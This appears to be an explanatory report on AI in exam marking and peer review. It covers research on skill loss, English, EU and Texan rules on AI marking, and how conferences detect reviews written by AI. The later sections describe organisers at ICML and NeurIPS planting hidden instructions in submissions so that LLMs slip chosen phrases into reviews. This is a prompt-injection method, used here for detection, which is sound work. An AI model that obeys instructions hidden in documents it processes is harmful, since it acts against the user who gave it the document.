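Hardly any experiments have followed people long enough to show a lasting loss of skill. The Turkish exam, the GPT-5 tests and the programmers' quiz were all given within an hour or two of people using AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that these studies do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, in which AI helped people while they had it but caused no detectable loss of skill and produced no learning that carried over.

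Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes an experiment that did test people later. Some players training for a game could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They learned less, and the difference was still there weeks after the training ended. Unlike the Turkish pupils, these players understood the drawback of relying on the AI. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on", yet players still clicked on it when a position got difficult. Warning people about over-reliance may therefore achieve less than changing when the tool offers help.

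*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covered a longer period of ordinary study, using data from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, including nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers expected AI use to change students' behaviour most on problems that a chatbot can easily solve and when nobody was supervising them. By comparing these cases with others, they estimate that AI reduced both the time students spent on such problems and how much they learned from them. This method is more informative than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it is not an experiment, and the problems chatbots solve easily may differ from the rest in ways that also changed over those years.

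*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* summarises a survey of 299 science and engineering students in which Choudhuri and colleagues propose that students who delegate work to AI get worse at working alone, which gives them more reason to delegate again. This is plausible, and Liu and colleagues offer a similar account of persistence, but so far it is a theory about what months of use would do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (May 2026) finds no basis for claims about whole populations in either direction, because the studies that can identify an effect are small and tied to one setting, while the large datasets do not record what people can do unaided.

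### People who assess for a living

These experiments tested students, online recruits and programmers. None tested examiners or peer reviewers, so any conclusion drawn from them about expert assessors is an inference.

The inference from programming is most convincing for newcomers. A new examiner learning to apply a mark scheme is in roughly the position of a programmer learning Trio. If she starts from marks proposed by an AI, she might mark all her scripts without learning to tell a good argument from a merely fluent one. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill in that experiment closest to catching an AI's marking errors.

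A faulty program often crashes or prints a warning, and the programmers without AI seem to have learned from this, but nothing similar alerts a marker who gives an essay the wrong mark. A trainee who marks alone could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times, so unaided practice may teach her less than it taught the programmers unless somebody shows her where she went wrong. Exam boards already give some of this feedback through standardisation and by slipping in scripts with an agreed mark, and they could do the same for examiners who use AI.

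Experienced examiners who rely on AI might lose a skill they already have. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study involved several medical centres, but it was observational, so other things may have changed when AI was introduced.

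The same may be true of examiners, but that inference is not very secure. Spotting a growth in a moving image depends largely on trained perception, whereas judging a history essay also takes knowledge of history, which an examiner who teaches the subject uses every week whether or not she marks. On that reasoning, a teacher who marks exams each summer should be safer than someone whose only contact with students' work is through marking. Likewise, a peer reviewer who still does her own research has a source of expertise besides reviewing, unless she also delegates much of that research to AI.

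Even an examiner with twenty years' experience has to work out each year how the new mark scheme treats awkward answers. The programmers' results suggest, again by inference, that long experience might not protect this part of her skill. Marking before she sees the AI's mark would keep her in practice and prevent anchoring.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a trial that randomly assigned teachers in a chain of Turkish schools to have an AI support tool or to carry on as usual. According to FutureEd, the trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in spring 2025, and the draft had not yet passed peer review. Most teachers used the tool to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils' intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the subject for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. Sungu suspects that teachers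 used the tool to replace their own work and hardly interacted with it. The trial did not examine marking or test the teachers' own abilities, but it is a reason not to assume that professionals will use AI more thoughtfully than their pupils.

An exam board also cannot safely rely on examiners to notice a decline in their own judgement. The Turkish pupils did not realise that they had learned less, although some of the programmers who used AI admitted feeling "lazy" and having gaps in their understanding. A board would learn more by having examiners mark some scripts without AI, before they start using it and again a year later, and comparing both sets of marks with those of senior examiners.

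## What law and regulators require of a mark

Exam boards and universities cannot always choose how much of a mark to leave to AI. A regulator may require a person to decide each mark, while data-protection law may only let a student ask for a person to reconsider it.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A lecturer sets a 1,500-word essay for 200 students, and an LLM proposes the marks. The lecturer, who has not yet opened the essays, approves all the marks in an hour. That gives him 18 seconds per essay, enough to read about 75 words at an ordinary speed. Reading every essay once would take about 20 hours.

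### Regulated qualifications in England

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, which issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Its policy paper takes a precautionary approach, under which supporters of AI marking have to produce the evidence before Ofqual will allow it (Ofqual, 2024).

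Human judgement is required partly because of how Ofqual defines an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from an awarding body, quotes the definition as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge what level a learner has reached. Software is not a person, so it cannot be an assessor. The rule also covers work that colleges mark themselves. Under Ofqual's general conditions, as Williamson summarises them, assessors must understand the criteria as well as apply them accurately and consistently. Ofqual doubts that current LLMs have this kind of understanding, so a model that applied the criteria perfectly might still not meet the conditions.

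Some machine marking is allowed. Ofqual distinguishes AI, which can adapt and act without a person, from computer-based marking in which human experts have set all the rules. A computer can mark a multiple-choice paper without anybody looking at the scripts because people have already decided what earns each mark. With an LLM, people write the mark scheme, but the model has to interpret it for answers that nobody foresaw. In a July 2026 speech quoted by Dyson (2026) in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, warned that AI can "extend beyond the rules initially set by humans". Older essay-scoring engines are harder to classify. They don't change while in use, but a statistical procedure rather than an expert sets the weight of each feature.

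Ofqual favours using AI in marker training and quality assurance. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. With AI used this way, an examiner's mark would stand unless another person changed it.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation, efficiency and economic growth, but the rules on marking do not seem to have changed. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association for teachers of deaf children, repeats Ofqual's assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same". In his July speech, Bauckham said that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but was "not actually as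 good as you might think" at marking. He also called for legislation to clarify what AI may and may not do.

The industry would like to go further than the current rule allows. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human oversight is part of using AI responsibly, not a reason to avoid AI. The association describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to a person when its confidence was low. An English awarding organisation would struggle to use this design under the current rule, because the AI would be the sole marker of every response it did not send to a person. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam platform, notes in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move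 faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

Suppose the 200 essays count towards a regulated vocational qualification at a college. An assessor has to judge each student's level against the criteria, and nobody can do that for an essay in 18 seconds. The lecturer might claim to be the assessor because Ofqual's definition includes people who review marking, but they haven't made that judgement. The AI is effectively the sole marker, so the college has almost certainly broken the rule.

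It is harder to say whether a slower human check of AI marks would comply, because Ofqual's documents differ. The 2024 policy rules out AI as the "sole" marker, while Williamson writes that using AI as "sole or primary marker" would not comply. On her wording, a lecturer who reads every essay but starts from the AI's marks could still be in breach. NCFE's guidance allows AI help with marks, so at least one awarding body seems to rely on the policy's narrower wording. Ofqual could clarify whether the person has to form a mark before seeing the AI's.

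### Universities and academic judgement

Ofqual's marking rules do not cover university degrees. Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026) records that a minister said in March that universities are autonomous and responsible for their own AI policies. Universities must still meet general standards. In November, EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reported that England's university regulator, the Office for Students, had warned that assessments must reliably measure students' knowledge and skills and that it could impose sanctions. The regulator was concerned about students submitting AI-generated work, but unreliable AI marks would presumably fail the same requirement.

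For an individual student, the more important law is the Higher Education Act 2004. It is the legal basis for the complaints scheme that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) runs for universities in England and Wales. The OIA cannot consider a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". A student can therefore complain that her university lost a page of her exam or ignored its own marking procedure, but not that an essay marked at 62 deserved 68. Courts in England have taken a similar approach to marks and degree classes.

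The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on "a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. For example, deciding whether a student handed in an essay on time does not take academic expertise, unlike deciding whether its argument is coherent.

Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking may put this protection at risk. The article is commentary by Jim Dickinson, an editor at the higher education site, and not a ruling by a court or the OIA. His argument runs roughly as follows:

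1. The law protects judgements that need an academic expert.
2. It can protect a mark only if an expert looked at the work and formed a view.
3. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.
4. Therefore a university may lose the protection if AI formed the mark and an academic only signed it off.

The OIA's draft new version of its scheme gives the argument some support. According to Dickinson, it describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. A model might have the expertise in some sense, but "someone" usually means a person.

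In one published OIA case, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. In a summary from July 2025, the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI-detection tool. The case did not settle what would happen if the marker had admitted using AI. It suggests that the marker's account would be central evidence, and that a university with AI built into its marking process could no longer simply deny such a claim.

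The first three steps of Dickinson's argument look sound. His conclusion depends on what the academic did before signing. If she read the essay, considered the proposed mark of 62 and agreed with it, she formed an expert opinion, even if anchoring on that number made her judgement worse. Dickinson doubts that an academic who saves time this way has really redone the thinking.

Even without the protection, the right mark for an essay would still be a matter for an academic expert, so the OIA would probably not award marks itself. The natural remedy would be for the university to have an expert mark the work properly. This would be a modest remedy for one student, but it would become expensive if 200 were affected.

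If the lecturer's essays count towards a degree, a student who complains that nobody read her work is raising a question of fact. The university's software might show 200 approvals between two and three o'clock. This log would prove only when he clicked, and it would look the same if he had spent the previous week reading the essays. He had not, so he could not truthfully say that he had formed a view of her essay. OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* also makes universities responsible for assessments that are "fair, valid, and reliable", so the student can complain about the process whether or not the argument about judgement succeeds.

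### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, at any level of education, as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. According to the Act's introductory recitals, such systems can determine the course of someone's education and career, and badly designed ones can discriminate. The category expressly includes systems whose evaluations are used to steer a student's learning, so software that marks a practice test and decides what the pupil studies next could also be high-risk.

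Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only look for departures from earlier human decisions. The recitals give the example of software that flags grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern. This is close to the quality assurance Ofqual favours. A tool that proposes the marks is unlikely to qualify, because it directly influences the result.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

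- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 sets separate duties for the organisation that uses the system. A university would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell students that it was using the system. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A university that turned a general chatbot into a marking tool might also acquire the provider's duties, because the Act can treat whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose as its provider.

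Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for marking systems until 2 December 2027, so a lecturer at an EU university who approves 200 marks in an hour this year does not yet cause a breach of Article 14.

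Even after that date, the answer would not be obvious. The lecturer might have completed the training, understand automation bias and be able to override any mark, yet still read none of the essays. Article 14 sets no minimum review time. It also does not require a person to confirm each mark, although the legislators wrote that kind of check into the same article for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

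Oversight still has to be effective, and a regulator could treat 200 approvals in an hour as evidence that the university had not given its lecturer the support he needed. The regulator would probably order the university to change the process, or fine it, but the students would not automatically get new marks.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more directly to the decision about each student. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. A university that feeds essays into an AI marker therefore has to comply with the GDPR.

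Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A grade that decides a university place very probably has such an effect, but a mark for an essay worth a tenth of a module may not.

It then matters how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as "solely" automated. When an algorithm awarded A-level grades in 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, relayed Ofqual's position that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved in the grades. EU guidance is more demanding and requires meaningful oversight, beyond a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

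In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders to use in deciding whether to give people credit. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, an AI's proposed mark could count as the decision when lecturers nearly always adopt it, although no ruling has explicitly applied this reasoning to marking.

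The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules.

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR as amended by the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| May an organisation take significant decisions by automated means alone? | No, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Generally yes, but with tight limits if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity |
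| When is a decision solely automated? | The text does not define it, but guidance looks for meaningful human oversight | When there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
| What can the person demand? | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

The two columns lead to different answers for the lecturer. His 200 clicks would be unlikely to count as meaningful involvement under either version. If the marks were significant enough, they would therefore be solely automated decisions, and an EU university would need one of the exceptions. Consent would be a weak one, since students can hardly refuse freely when the university controls their degrees. A UK university could carry on, provided it told students, let them contest their marks and had a person intervene on request. It would also need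 a lawful basis for using the data, as for any processing.

Burges Salmon, a law firm, has likened Ofqual's ban on AI as sole marker to Article 22. The resemblance was always partial, because Ofqual's rule covers trivial marks as well as important ones and has no exception for consent. The 2025 Act has made the two less alike. In the UK, the same hour of clicking through AI marks could now be lawful as data processing, but it could breach Ofqual's rules if the essays count towards a regulated qualification, or weaken the university's defence if they count towards a degree.

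### Machine scoring in Texas

Texas lets software score written answers in its state tests, called STAAR, without a person looking at most of them. Pupils take the tests from third grade (about eight years old) to high school, where they normally have to pass several to graduate. A redesign in 2023 added many more questions with written answers, and the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, introduced an automated scoring engine that December.

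The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the agency built the system with about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. The engine scores every written answer, and about a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers. That quarter includes answers the engine scores with low confidence and answers of a kind it does not recognise, such as those with slang or words in another language. The agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

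Officials emphasised that the engine was not generative AI like ChatGPT. It resembles the older scoring systems trained on human marks, so its record is weak evidence of how a prompted LLM would perform. But the legal arrangement doesn't depend on the type of software. The state decides how the test works and how many answers people read, and most individual scores need no human decision.

School districts objected soon after the change, and some superintendents suspected the engine when many more written answers got zero in the December 2023 tests. The agency replied that students who sit the tests in December, often for a second time, differ from those who sit them in spring. This is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the rise, but comparing the two groups can't show whether the engine was too harsh. A better test would be to have people score a random sample of the December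 answers without seeing the engine's scores.

Texas also uses the results to grade schools and districts from A to F, so in August 2024 several districts sued to stop that year's ratings. They argued, among other things, that state law required independent evidence that the test was valid and reliable, and that there was none for the test with the new scoring. A judge blocked the ratings, but an appeals court later sided with the state, which published them in August 2025. Having a person sign off each score would not have provided evidence that the whole system worked, which the districts were asking for.

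Texas would not require the lecturer's hour of approvals. If his 200 essays were STAAR answers, about 50 would go to human scorers and the other 150 would keep the engine's scores. A family that doubted one of those scores could request a rescore, and would pay a fee only if the score didn't change. Students therefore get a human judgement only if the software flags their answers or their family or school knows to ask for one.

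## How venues detect reviews written by AI

Most conferences trust reviewers to follow the rules on AI and to declare what they used. Organisers who want to check have two main methods. They can run a text classifier on a finished review to estimate whether AI wrote it, or they can put a hidden mark in the paper. A hidden mark is an instruction for LLMs to use certain phrases in the review, placed where a human reader would not normally see it. If those phrases appear in the review, the reviewer probably gave the paper to an LLM.

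Companies train commercial classifiers on large collections of human text and AI imitations of it. Simpler, free detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because LLMs tend to choose likely words.

| | Text classifier | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The wording of the review | Pre-selected phrases in the review |
| What a flag suggests | AI produced much of the wording | An LLM received the paper and its text ended up in the review |
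| Main risk of a false accusation | AI-polished text, or a person who writes like an LLM | Coincidence, or a reviewer who quotes the hidden text |
| Can organisers use it on old reviews? | Yes | No, they must mark the paper first |

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the hidden-mark method that ICML later used. They object to judging reviews by style, because even a method with a low average error rate can wrongly accuse the same reviewer every time if that person naturally writes like an LLM. People's writing also changes as they read more AI text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how people write now.

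### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, of which AI wrote 10%, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the AI reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The detector would flag 900 of the 1,000 AI reviews and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so a human would have written one in 11 of the flagged reviews.

If *b* is the share of reviews that AI wrote, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

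share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other two figures, all of them invented.

| AI-written reviews | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10% | 3% | 900 | 270 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 900 | about 1 | 0.1% |

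When AI reviews are rare, most of the reviews a detector flags can be human-written, even if its error rates haven't changed. In the first row, the detector flags 9.9% of all reviews, almost exactly the true share, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A detector can therefore estimate well how common AI reviews are and still be too unreliable to justify accusing individual reviewers.

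An error rate of 9% might be acceptable if a flag only led a senior committee member to read the review closely, but not if it led to an automatic penalty. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026). At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could lead to about 75 wrongful accusations.

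### How random phrases limit false accusations

With hidden marks, organisers can control the risk of coincidence without knowing anything about how people write. They draw the phrases at random from a long list, so a reviewer's style cannot affect the draw. If a human review happens to contain *m* of the *N* phrases on the list, the chance that it contains both of two randomly drawn phrases is

*m*(*m* − 1) ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)].

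ICML's list had 170,000 phrases. If a review contained ten of them by chance, the probability of a false match would be about 1 in 321 million. Across 30,000 such reviews, the probability of at least one false match would be about 1 in 10,700.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false flag in a whole set of reviews. The usual way to control it is to divide the permitted error among all the reviews, but Rao and colleagues show that with many reviews this can make the test too strict to flag anything. Their test instead starts by counting how often phrases from the list occur in the reviews, ignoring which phrases the organisers drew. If they occur too often, it sets aside some of the reviews or phrases responsible. The test produced no false flags in a trial on more than 10,000 reviews.

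### What happened at ICML 2026

ICML put hidden marks in every submission but acted only on reviews under Policy A, which bans LLMs. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 795 | Flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews |
| 506 | Reviewers who wrote at least one of them |
| 398 | Those among the 506 who were also reciprocal reviewers for an active submission |
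| 108 | The rest of the 506 |
| 497 | Papers rejected as a result, about 2% of submissions |
| 51 | Reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged |

A reciprocal reviewer is the person designated on a submission to review for the conference in return. ICML rejected a submission if its reciprocal reviewer broke Policy A. Agarwal and colleagues' post at first wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. They corrected it on 26 March, explaining that 108 of the reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The other 398 account for the 497 papers, so some must have been the designated reviewer for more than one.

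ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, which left some committee members looking for replacements.

The organisers put the family-wise error rate for Policy A reviews at 0.0001, a 1 in 10,000 chance that even one of these reviews matched by coincidence. That figure doesn't cover reviewers who noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in their reviews, so a person inspected every flagged review to rule this out. Some reviewers also wrote to the organisers to admit the violation, but the organisers don't say how many.

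False accusations therefore seem very unlikely, but ICML probably missed many violations. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only some of the most careless cases, where a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and pastes in its output. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher.

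### What reviewers objected to at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any "unsanctioned" LLM but lets them use chatbots for background research. Hidden marks suit this rule well because they show whether an LLM received the paper, and asking a chatbot about a general concept would not trigger one. But some volunteers in the conference's own experiment are allowed to use an LLM while reviewing, so the organisers would need to exclude permitted uses before punishing anyone.

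Several reviewers noticed the hidden text and complained on social media, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One was Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover who had eight papers to review. He initially rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate the review, which NeurIPS prohibits. He withdrew his complaint after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online.

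Auer worries that other reviewers may have made the same mistake and not corrected it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it asks reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if the reviewer gets in touch. A general notice that organisers might add such text to papers would have reduced the risk to innocent authors, although it would also have alerted the people NeurIPS hoped to catch.

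Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the phrases in the instruction were also identical, ICML's argument about coincidence would not apply directly, because it depends on a separate random draw for each paper. NeurIPS may well have other safeguards, but it declined to discuss the details because this would make the method less effective. Outsiders therefore can't check its false-alarm rate as they can, at least roughly, for ICML.

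### Where the 21% figure came from

The best-known estimate is that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written reviews of his work and offered a reward to anyone who would check all the conference's reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, took up the offer and scanned 75,800 reviews. *Скандал в света на ИИ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, recounts this from a report in *Nature*.

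Pangram sorted the reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and classified 21% (about 15,900) as fully AI-generated. This figure is the company's estimate from its own classifier, although Semafor later reported that the conference itself had "found" it.

In March 2026 Saha and colleagues tested how well such classifiers distinguish different kinds of AI help. They started with 3,499 reviews from conferences between 2013 and 2017, before ChatGPT. They then used LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, to polish those reviews, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows how often two commercial classifiers labelled a review "AI" rather than "Mixed" or "Human".

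| How the review was produced | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| LLM wrote it from the paper and general instructions | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Person wrote it and LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |

The classifiers were good at recognising reviews written entirely by an LLM. But many venues let reviewers polish their writing with an LLM, and a false-alarm rate of 3% is far too high for those venues. At a conference with 75,000 polished reviews, it would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations. Pangram's false-alarm rate on polished reviews ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%, depending on which model did the polishing. Pangram also labelled at least 1% of human reviews "AI" after software had translated them into another language and back, which is a concern for reviewers who write in another language and translate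 their reviews into English.

The classifiers' training data may have included the old human reviews, so the figures in the last row could be too favourable. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced ICML's hidden marks, so the criticism of classifiers comes partly from someone who developed an alternative. The data and code are public, so others can check the results.

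Polishing alone probably explains little of the 21%. Suppose every ICLR review that wasn't fully AI-generated had been polished, and Pangram made errors at the rates in the table. The false flags would account for about 2.5 percentage points, leaving a true figure of about 19%. (This is only a rough check, because the classifier that Saha and colleagues tested dates from January 2026 and may differ from the one Pangram used in November.)

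The second row of the table shows the larger problem. A reviewer might read a paper, decide what was wrong with it and have an LLM turn her points into a full review. Pangram would very probably call the result fully AI-generated, although the criticisms were hers. In the test, main points averaging 163 words became reviews averaging 679 words, so most of the wording came from AI. Using an LLM this way would break a rule that allows only polishing, but it isn't the same as letting an LLM judge the paper.

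The 21% figure is therefore a plausible estimate of the share of reviews whose wording came mostly from an LLM. It is not a good estimate of the share of reviewers who left the judgement to an LLM, because nobody knows how many supplied the main points themselves. The same caution applies to studies that use a classifier's labels to compare the scores of human and AI reviewers.

ICLR used detection tools only to flag cases for senior committee members to examine. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, reviewers could face penalties for false claims, invented references and other signs of careless LLM use. One reviewer had complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. A senior member can confirm such a mistake by opening the paper, and the mistake would make the review unreliable even if a person had written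 it.

### When a classifier's score leads to rejection

NeurIPS 2026 went further with its position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, and used Pangram to reject some of them. The conference allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes to these papers. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied.

Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share it flags as the paper's score. The proportion of submissions scoring at least 90% was 42.7% with passages of 250 to 350 words and 12.7% with passages of about 100 words. The organisers used the shorter passages to reduce the risk of overstating AI use. They rejected 77 papers solely for scoring at least 90%, and the other 101 for lower scores combined with evidence such as a missing or negative declaration of AI use.

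The organisers tested permitted kinds of editing on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because Pangram could wrongly flag 26% of passages with a given kind of editing and still flag none in ten about one time in 20. A better check used 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT appeared, and none scored even 50%. Those results show that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human writing, but not how it would score a whole paper polished by an LLM.

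Saha and colleagues note that their 3% error rate for short reviews doesn't apply directly to whole papers. If errors in different passages were independent, a polished paper would be very unlikely to have most of its passages flagged. But one author's style might cause the same error throughout a paper, and the study's data cannot rule this out.

Those 123 submissions faced rejection unless their authors could show a version from before they used AI, another from just after, and the final text. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance. Such a record is better evidence than a classifier can provide, but requiring it puts the burden of proof on authors, some of whom may have followed the rules without saving their drafts.

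### Deterrence against trust

Supporters of hidden marks argue that rules mean little if people can break them without consequences. Agarwal and colleagues present ICML's penalties as a way to protect trust, because the flagged reviewers had promised not to use LLMs. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" and that people were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without making any effort.

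Auer thinks a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on" because it treats reviewers as suspects. Atito calls hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that does not address the bigger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because they are the most visible point of failure. Overloaded reviewers may well turn to LLMs because they lack time, and catching them does not reduce the number of papers.

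ICML can defend itself well against the charge of bad faith because no reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, and the use of hidden marks was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Authors who had asked for a review without LLMs also had a reasonable claim to one. The penalty is harder to defend when it applies to co-authors, who may not have known how the designated reviewer was working.

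No one yet knows whether the marks deter anyone. The 795 flagged reviews came from people who were not deterred, and ICML had no unchecked group of Policy A reviewers for comparison. A fall in flagged reviews next year would not settle the question, because reviewers could be complying or the method could be catching fewer violations.

### Why a flag does not show who judged the paper

Exam boards slip answers with agreed scores into examiners' work to check how well the examiners grade. Hidden marks are a similar check, but they show a conference only that an LLM was involved.

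Detecting AI use does not measure how carefully a reviewer judged a paper. Suppose one reviewer spends a day on a paper, writes down eight criticisms, has an LLM draft the review from the paper and her notes, and checks every sentence. A hidden mark could expose her use of AI, and the flag would be correct under ICML's Policy A. Another reviewer skims the abstract, types "limited novelty, weak experiments" and submits a low score without using AI. No AI detector should flag his review, although he did far less to judge the paper.

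Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a flag shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing the review. They say they are not judging the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. A flag is enough to enforce a complete ban, because any use breaks it, but not to enforce a rule that allows AI help as long as the reviewer forms the judgement.

To enforce such a rule, a conference would have to test whether the reviewer can justify the review, for example by asking her to defend two of its criticisms. Notes or drafts from before she used the LLM would also help. Spending fifteen minutes on each of ICML's 795 flagged reviews would take about 200 hours, which is a lot for volunteers but feasible for a large committee. The conference could put the same questions to people who wrote suspiciously thin reviews without AI, which no AI detector is designed to find.
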